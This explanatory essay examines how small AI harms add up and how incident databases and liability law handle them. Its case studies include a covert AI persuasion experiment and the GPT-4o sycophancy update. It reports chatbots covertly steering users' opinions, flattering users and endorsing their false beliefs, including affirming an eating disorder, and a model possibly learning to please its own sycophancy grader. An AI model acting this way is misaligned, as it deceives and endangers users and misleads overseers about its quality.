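# Individual and Aggregate Harm as Units of Accountability for AI Systems

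## How small harms add up, and what accountability requires

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means the people who build or run an AI system answer for the harm it does. They may have to explain the harm, stop it, pay for it or accept a penalty. The unit of accountability is what a rule counts when it holds them responsible: single events, injured people, the rate of injury per use, or the total damage across everyone affected. Existing frameworks for AI incidents assess events one at a time, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

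Accountability based on individual events suits acute incidents better than aggregate harm. An acute incident is a single event, datable and visible on its own, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Aggregate harm is large only when summed over many interactions or many people. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can serve nearly all of them well on nearly every occasion and still cause a lot of aggregate harm. Does such harm need different means of detection and redress from those used for a single serious accident?

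### The arithmetic

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously bad advice once in every million exchanges. At a billion exchanges a day, it would give such advice a thousand times a day.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT received more than 3 billion user messages a day and had about 700 million weekly users (Newsio, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users*, 2025). At that volume, one bad answer per million messages would mean 3,000 bad answers a day and about 1.1 million a year. Yet the product would look fine to almost everyone who uses it, because the average user would send about 1,560 messages a year and have roughly a 1 in 640 chance of getting a bad answer in that time.

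It probably looks fine to a tester too. Someone who reads 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges has about a 1% chance of finding a bad one. To have a 95% chance, the tester would have to read about 3 million.

The number of messages here is the exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. For other products it could be users, decisions or miles driven. The paper points out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. If use triples while the rate of harm per use halves, total harm goes up by half even though the product has become safer. Whether the company has improved therefore depends on whether it is judged by the rate or the total.

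### Three shapes of aggregate harm

The sum can build up in different ways, and they leave different evidence behind.

Aggregate harm may consist of rare but severe injuries scattered among many users. Each victim usually knows they are injured, but can't see the link to other victims or to the product, because the same injury also happens to people who never used it.

A harm may also be visible only when someone compares groups. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, cites a widely used health-scoring system that consistently put Black Americans in a lower risk group than their actual condition called for. A patient can't tell from their own score how other people were scored. Some legal writers would call this a probabilistic wrong, meaning that a court can find that the group was harmed even though nobody can identify the individual victims.

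The remaining shape is a slight effect on nearly everyone, and there is a good experiment on it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

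Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point if the question were a yes-or-no vote on a $1,500 monthly income, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The experiment didn't measure an effect on 100 million voters, so multiplying its one-point estimate to get a million votes is an extrapolation. The 95% confidence interval on that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the same multiplication gives anything from 1.6 million votes in the wrong direction to 3.7 million in the intended one. The finer-grained attitude scale gives better evidence of some effect, though its interval also just touches zero. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added home page prompts that steered them toward economic topics. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never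 had a conversation in which basic income came up. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people hold firm views, and they would expect smaller effects on a polarized one. But they also kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, and a determined company could make a model more persuasive through training than instructions alone would.

An effect measured in three thousand people may not stay the same when a hundred million get the same treatment, so multiplying it could give the wrong total. Even in the experiment, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. A national campaign would give journalists, rivals and auditors far more chances to notice and respond.

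The experiment does show how hard a slight effect is to detect. Even with random assignment, an untreated comparison group and 2,566 people in the final survey, the researchers barely detected the effect. Seven earlier weekly surveys, each with a single question on the subject, did not detect it. An outsider observing a real product would have none of those advantages.

### Detecting, attributing, repairing, deterring

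Holding someone to account for harm involves detecting the harm, attributing it to a cause, repairing it as far as money or correction can, and deterring the next instance. All four tasks are easier when the harm comes from an acute incident.

Small harms that add up can be hard to detect. In safety work, an incident is an event that someone can record as one entry, with a date, a system and a harm or near miss. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) observe in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, while a gradual change in a user's confidence or reliance on an assistant may leave nothing comparable to inspect. Even when every event is visible, someone who grades each one separately can miss the total harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes an episode in which the chatbot Grok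 was at one point producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. By the paper's assessment, each image might rate a severity of 2 or 3, and the millions together a 4 or 5.

Attributing harm to a product often requires statistics, starting with the background rate, which is how often the harm would occur without the product. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 non-users suffer some injury in a year, compared with 15 in every 10,000 otherwise similar users. The relative risk, the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, is 1.5. If the comparison is sound, the product accounts for five of those fifteen injuries. This establishes general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm, but it doesn't identify which five injuries the product caused. Specific causation, proof that the product injured a particular person, requires further evidence, and for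 ten of the fifteen the claim would be false. When a car strikes a pedestrian and breaks their leg, there is no need to estimate a background rate because the cause is evident.

Li and colleagues note that if a user grows more isolated while talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both may be true.

Repairing a harm depends on bringing a claim to someone who can grant it. In a mass tort, courts manage many separate injury suits over one product together, but each plaintiff still needs individual proof. In a class action, a few people bring one suit on behalf of everyone the defendant's conduct affected in the same way. Scattered severe injuries tend to lead to mass torts, since each person's medical history differs. A class action fits better when the conduct affected everyone alike and no single claim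 would be worth a lawyer's time. Neither helps much when people don't know that anything happened to them.

Deterrence follows from the other three. If damages exactly match each victim's loss, but only one victim in a hundred traces the injury to its source and sues, the company pays for 1% of the harm it does and has that much less reason to fix the fault. Public enforcement, in which a regulator or government lawyer acts against the company on the public's behalf, can close some of the gap. It doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue, but somebody still has to find the harm.

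### Does accountability need a victim?

Smuha (2021) argues in *Beyond the individual* that law built around an identifiable victim misses much of the harm AI does. The paper separates three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A person the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of those individual harms across everyone in that position. Societal harm is damage to the interest everyone has, including people the system never scans, in living in a society that treats its members equally, so it is not a sum of individual harms.

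Smuha argues that private lawsuits fail against such practices, largely regardless of how harmful the practices are, for three reasons. People often don't know that an opaque system has harmed them, or can't prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). If they do know, their own share of the harm may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the "threshold problem"). And they may have consented in exchange for a personal benefit that doesn't help the other people whom the practice harms (the "egocentrism problem"). Smuha proposes remedies modeled on European environmental law, under which authorities assess a project's impact before it goes ahead, a public agency monitors the environment, and members of the public can challenge certain decisions without showing that they were personally injured.

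Lu makes a similar argument but puts more weight on accumulation. Lu writes that algorithmic harms are ubiquitous, intangible and aggregative, so each seems negligible even when the total is not. A single act of manipulation may be innocuous, for example, but a hundred can shape a person's decisions. Lu proposes that developers assess cumulative effects, that individuals have rights to opt in or out depending on the stakes, and that companies be required to disclose the harms they anticipate. Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, raises a similar concern in *Collective Societal Risks*. She argues that EU regulation focuses on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and fails to capture gradual effects on a whole population.

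The diagnosis of the lawsuits seems right, but the claim about accumulation needs more evidence than Lu offers. Lu concedes that causal links between algorithms and, for example, teenagers' psychiatric disorders have been hard to establish. Small effects also don't always add up. In the persuasion experiment, the third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Even the high group averaged fewer than two such conversations, so the experiment hardly tests the effect of a hundred manipulations, but it does mean that accumulation should be measured in each case. Smuha's societal harm is difficult to establish for a different reason. If it goes beyond the sum of individual harms, counting users can't establish it, and Smuha accepts that finding metrics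 for something like the rule of law is harder than measuring an oil spill.

The traditional reply is that liability is a debt one person owes another for having wronged them, not a general device for reducing harm. The classic American statement is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a plaintiff must show a wrong to herself, not just carelessness toward someone else. On this view, tiny setbacks across a population give nobody a claim if none of them wrongs anybody, though their sum may be a reason for a tax or a regulation.

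Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would instead assign liability by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it, which makes the absence of a personal wrong much less of an obstacle. The test covers physical harm but excludes AI financial advice, because market losses hit everyone at once and nobody can insure them. A fault in one model that affects all its users at once might be uninsurable for the same reason.

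Another objection is that counting only harms leaves out AI's benefits. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* contends that liability rules for AI-aided decisions discourage companies from using AI even where it would make decisions fairer. Anyone who adds up tiny harms should also add up tiny benefits. If each of 3 billion daily messages saved its sender one minute, the total would be about 5,700 years of human time every day. Smuha expressly sets AI's benefits aside, which is reasonable in a paper about gaps in the law, but it means the paper doesn't weigh them against the harms.

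How much force this has depends on the shape of the harm. Where nearly everyone bears a slight cost and nearly everyone gets a slight gain, it makes sense to subtract one from the other. Where a few people suffer grave injuries, a minute saved for each of the others pays none of their medical bills. (A product that prevents more injuries of the same kind than it causes, as the makers of driverless cars say theirs do, is a harder case.)

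### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard test of whether effects that nobody notices can amount to a serious wrong when there are no benefits to subtract. In the case he calls the Bad Old Days, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day each victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made any one of them perceptibly worse off.

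Parfit thinks it absurd to say that the torturers have stopped doing wrong, and it is hard to disagree. He offers two explanations of why they still act wrongly. If a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, then each torturer still inflicts great suffering in total, spread over a thousand victims. If it can't, then each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together inflicts the suffering. Either way, "nobody could feel what I did" is no defence. Parfit adds that ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who has done great harm faces someone with an obvious complaint. Smuha's threshold problem is much the same idea applied to courts.

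An AI feed that nudges the same person a thousand times resembles the Bad Old Days, where each victim can complain about everything the torturer did that day. Several companies that each wear down the same users a little resemble the harmless torturers. But one company that has one slight effect on each of a hundred million people resembles neither, because it may leave none of them badly off. It is closer to Parfit's Single Torturer, who acts alone, finds the victims already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and presses the button once. Parfit believes this torturer also acts wrongly, but admits that some people disagree. If the torturer does act wrongly, it can only be because of the press's total effect on the victims. The idea of an aggregate wrong, conduct that wrongs no individual but amounts to a wrong when everyone affected is considered together, rests on this more contested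 judgment.

Philosophers have also disputed how Parfit frames the problem. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment, which weighs the chance of a harm together with its size, deals better with supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. With a chatbot, what looks like a negligible effect on each of a million users may be a one-in-a-million chance of grave harm to each, in which case about one user can be expected to suffer that harm, even if nobody has identified that person.

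Parfit also stipulates that the total harm is severe pain and that the torturers know this. In real cases, both are hard to establish. His group-based principle requires each torturer to know the facts and believe that enough of the others will act. A company whose product makes a hundred million people very slightly worse off may not know it unless it measures the effect, and a rule that punishes only knowing harm would give it a reason not to measure.

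## The AI Incident Database: a record built from single events

The AI Incident Database is the most prominent public record of harm from AI, and its unit of record is a single event. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018, hoping to do for AI what accident records had done for aviation. He opened it to the public in November 2020. Most of its material comes from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

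### From news story to record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) shows editors how an entry is made, using the example of a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. Somebody submits a news story about the motion through an online form, giving its web address, author, dates and full text. The story becomes a "report", a piece of evidence about an event. An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor attaches the report to it and later adds any follow-up articles, judge's sanction or apology from the firm, so that all the reports about the motion count as one incident.

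If no record exists yet, the editor checks that the story describes a specific event and an identifiable AI system, and that at least one source supports the essentials. The harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience and be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without the AI. The motion qualifies because it reached a court. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, they would usually not count as an incident.

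The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, dates the incident to the day of filing, and fills in who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess the developer from a law firm's client list, so the developer field may not end up naming any company.

Classification is the last step, and many records have not been classified. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had been classified by type of harm and 188 by technical cause. Annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential, because press reports often don't establish the cause. Software may take over some of this work. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a way to match new reports to existing incidents, and the AI Incident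 Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that scores the severity of each incident and includes a confidence rating.

### One flaw, thousands of conversations

The database's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm.

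*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced issues and variants two years after the database's launch. Its example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none documented a misidentified Palestinian, so the editors had no event to record. They could file the reports as an issue instead. If somebody reported every misidentification, writing up each one would soon take all the editors' time, so they would file the repeats as variants of the first case.

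If a chatbot gives dangerous advice 3,000 times a day, as in the earlier arithmetic, the editors can't write an incident for each case, because they add only about one a day. They could save labor by writing one incident and attaching variants, but the incident count would then rise by only one. Most of the 3,000 would never reach the editors, since somebody has to report even a variant. Atherton and McGregor also usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error.

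The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also has a single entry, so a count of incidents gives it the same weight as one defective court motion. Dutch authorities, relying in part on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between treating the scandal as one event and treating each family's harm as a separate event.

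Atherton and McGregor tell editors that if a source shows only a statistical disparity between groups, without identifiable events, it is an issue "until the underlying incidents can be resolved". This puts a harm that has already happened and been measured in the same category as one that hasn't happened yet. Paeth and colleagues took a broader view in 2024, writing that the database does index harms that may be unobservable in any individual, such as YouTube reportedly recommending election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. They added that such incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare.

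There is a good reason for strictness. Atherton and McGregor point out that thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage don't make it an incident, because an incident requires harm, whatever the scale. But the racially biased health score that Lu cites does cause harm, and the evidence for that harm is statistical.

### The OECD's wider definitions and its news monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, uses a definition of "incident" that can more easily include accumulated harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm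 of one of these kinds. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't done so.

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system injured someone | Incident | Incident or serious incident |
| A near miss | Incident | Hazard |
| A dangerous flaw has harmed nobody so far | Issue | Hazard |
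| Many small harms have one cause | One incident with variants, or an issue if nobody can identify the events | Incident, possibly a serious one |

Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" partly so that smaller incidents could together count as a serious incident. They don't specify how many it would take or over what period, and they let each jurisdiction decide what is serious.

The OECD's automated monitor makes little use of that latitude because it starts from news events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, write summaries, and merge entries that seem to be duplicates. The system adds new articles to an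 event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for months can therefore produce several entries. The monitor does not record harm that builds up for years without making news.

### What the counts measure

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monthly count is also growing and reached 435 at the start of 2026. Its monitor lists about 19,660 incidents and hazards in all, though the OECD says these have fallen as a share of AI news.

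The OECD's monthly figure is more than ten times the database's, a gap that reflects their different methods more than actual differences in harm. Like any raw count of incidents, both figures also depend on how much people use AI, how much harm each use causes, and how much of that harm is reported. Suppose AI use doubled in 2025. If the press was as likely as before to cover any given harm, the 55% rise means that harm per use fell by 22%. If the press became half as likely to cover it, harm per use rose by 55%. The database doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish these cases, so nobody can compute a rate of harm from it.

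Atherton and McGregor themselves tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and to underrepresent harm that happens inside private organizations or through ordinary administration. The definition used by another collection, the AIAAIC repository, also favors sudden, public events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes it as defining an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public.

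*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to supply the missing denominator by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, which combines numbers of users, computing volume and spending. It finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents. But the incident index mixes actual harms, thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits, and the paper calls it a very noisy signal. The comparison is some evidence that harm per use is falling, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that rate. Press data can be used more safely to study press coverage itself. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) does this by grouping stories into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the coverage.

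### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could credibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. After a pilot, two team members coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. For each incident, they recorded up to one harm to the individual child, one wider harm to society, and the failure closest to the harm. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

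The most common harms to individual children concerned dignity and how AI depicted them (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409). Sexualization and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The main failure was in how people deployed, designed or governed the system in 779 cases, misuse in 297, and a technical failure of the model in 196. Jiao and colleagues conclude that model testing alone can't anticipate the most commonly documented harms to children. That seems right, though they acknowledge that the exact split is provisional because agreement on how to classify failures was modest.

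They also acknowledge that slowly accumulating harms, such as dependence and subtle persuasion, "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". Addiction or compulsive use accounts for only 79 of their incidents, and they warn against inferring that it matters less than sexualization. One of their cases is a fourteen-year-old who talked with a companion chatbot on Character.AI for months and died by suicide. They note that the conversations as a whole could end in harm even if no single message crossed a safety threshold. They code the incident as a loss of life. If the boy had survived but remained dependent on the chatbot, there would probably have been no news story and no entry.

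Jiao and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose incidents, with details such as the child's age band. This would make the record less dependent on journalists, but a company can disclose only the incidents it recognizes.

### What a single event can teach

Single events have advantages for learning how to prevent harm. The AI Incident Database attributes part of an 81-fold fall in air travel fatalities per passenger mile since 1970 to the industry's continual examination of its own failures. A crash investigation can identify the part that failed and the procedure that should have caught it, whereas a rising accident rate only shows that something is wrong. One case can also be enough to identify a fix. The persuasion experiment needed thousands of people to detect a slight effect, but if an attacker gets a support chatbot to hand over one customer's account, the company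 already knows which permission to remove.

Near misses provide the same lessons as accidents without the injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Aviation workers have sent more than 2 million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, an approach known as blameless reporting.

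Incident reports can yield a rate if reporting is nearly complete and the exposure is known. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems, so dividing the reported collisions by the number of flights gives a usable rate.

AI has little of this so far. Wei and Heim find that the public AI databases often lack the information needed for safety learning. This is to be expected, since editors work from news stories and can't examine the systems involved. The aviation model also doesn't transfer easily. When US railroads got a similar program, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

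### Records that can end up in court

The companies that run AI systems have much of the missing detail. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the database was supposed to be one of many, with companies and governments contributing their own records, but that after eight years this hasn't happened. McGregor attributes this to liability, because cataloging incidents documents harm, which a plaintiff must establish to win damages. A candid account of what went wrong would help the plaintiff's case if it turned up in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. The people best able to explain a failure therefore have a strong reason not to write the explanation down. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

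McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have decades of experience coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this serves both companies and the public. Collecting evidence that could make powerful companies pay damages is politically much harder, so McGregor would leave other safety incidents until governments have built the capacity to handle them.

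The diagnosis is persuasive. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. But McGregor's advice could make it harder for victims to sue. A pedestrian hit by a car can sue with medical records and witnesses. If a harm shows up only across a million conversations, the company's records may be the only evidence, and keeping them out of court could leave the victims with no case. Beginning with security also leaves aggregate harm until last, since a break-in usually has a date, a target and an attacker.

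### Changing what people report

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries and identify seven choices that their designers face:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security incidents
- how far a risk must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
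- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report

They define incidents as events and don't design for aggregate harm, but some of these choices could be adapted to it.

Letting more people report is the easiest change, and it would help most with severe injuries scattered among many users. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. An AI company is therefore likely to hear about problems first, and by pooling complaints it may see a pattern that no single user can (the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a test of this). More reporters won't help with harm that nobody notices, such as the bias in the health scores.

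To capture aggregate harm, an incident-reporting rule would have to be triggered by a rate rather than a single event. A company might have to notify a regulator when complaints of a certain kind pass a set number per million conversations, or when its system's error rate for one group is some multiple of the rate for another. These terms would need precise definitions. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear American reporting rules by denying that defects existed. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. A company that reports a rate has even more ways to avoid disclosure, because it can dispute what counts as a complaint or a conversation.

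Such reports would also have to be mandatory, because only the company knows its exposure and the railroad example shows how few companies may report voluntarily. After a report, the regulator would need the power to audit the company's figures. Anonymity matters less, although if reports are fully anonymous, nobody can tell whether ten complaints came from ten injured users or one.

Separate reporting systems for learning and accountability might solve part of McGregor's problem. Wei and Heim find that a single system rarely serves both goals, and suggest that policymakers may need one for each. Companies could send detailed accounts of failures to a body like NASA, with protection from discovery, and report rates and exposure to a regulator without that protection. They would probably fight hard against reporting to the regulator, because an injury rate well above the background rate is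 evidence of general causation.

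## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault spread across all conversations

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after many complaints. It explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

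### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI refines a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory and to how current its data was. Each had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also report, in the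 New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

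OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

The doubts came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. On either account, OpenAI had good numbers from users and a bad impression from a few staff. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

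The A/B test aggregated results across many users, but it missed an aggregate fault because it measured users' approval. If users like being flattered, a larger trial only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers had far less data, but they judged the quality of the replies.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

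### Why flattery matters at scale

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the user's message signals that belief. In an example from *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a model agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 because the user said so. The same answer would be only an arithmetic error if the user had not suggested it. OpenAI used the word more broadly, to include fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

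Training can turn a mild human preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies and a reward function learns to predict their choices. Training then raises the expected reward, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose people choose the agreeable reply over the honest one 55% of the time. In the most common version of the method, the agreeable reply earns an extra reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that used to agree with a user's mistake 10% of the time would now do so about 45% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a bias that is barely visible in any one comparison can become obvious in the finished model.

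A single flattering reply usually does no harm, and the person with the cereal cafe was joking. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and some of them were asking sincerely about their savings, marriages or health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation.

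An A/B test would probably miss rare injuries even if it were designed to detect them. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 people out of 500 million, but a trial with 50,000 users would have about a 60% chance of including no seriously harmed users. Even if the trial included one, that person might have given the model's responses a thumbs-up.

A company also can't assume that a version is good for people because they come back to it daily. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more.

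### What kind of event was it?

The episode had a start date, a cause and a remedy, even though no single conversation defined it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". A product recall is perhaps a closer comparison, since a carmaker can withdraw a model with bad brakes before anyone crashes, and OpenAI withdrew its update without citing any injured user.

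OpenAI judged a version of the model, which is a convenient unit for some kinds of aggregate harm. A new version reaches everyone at about the same time, so users notice how it differs from the old one, and the company can roll it back. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the flattery would probably count as an "issue" until somebody documented a harm, and then as a single "incident" with variants.

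One weakness of comparing versions is that the old version may also be harmful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored was from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

In March, before the update, Altman and other executives received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Families have since sued over deaths they blame on GPT-4o. ChatGPT may therefore have done less harm in the few days in April when users found it absurd than in the months before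 and after, when it flattered users enough to endanger some of them but not enough to set off mass complaints.

The rollback also did not undo the harm to people who had already acted on bad advice. In its two accounts, OpenAI described no effort to find them. At the time, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

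### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Experts interviewed in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) saw no easy fix.

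OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model in August 2025, reports the results of sycophancy tests. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early trials on real traffic, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

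This looks like a real improvement, but if the same grader produced both the training reward and the test score, part of the gain may come from the model learning what that grader scores highly. OpenAI also published only the relative fall, so prevalence could have dropped from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. At 3 billion messages a day, a drop from 10% would leave about 90 million sycophantic replies, and a drop from 1% would leave about 9 million.

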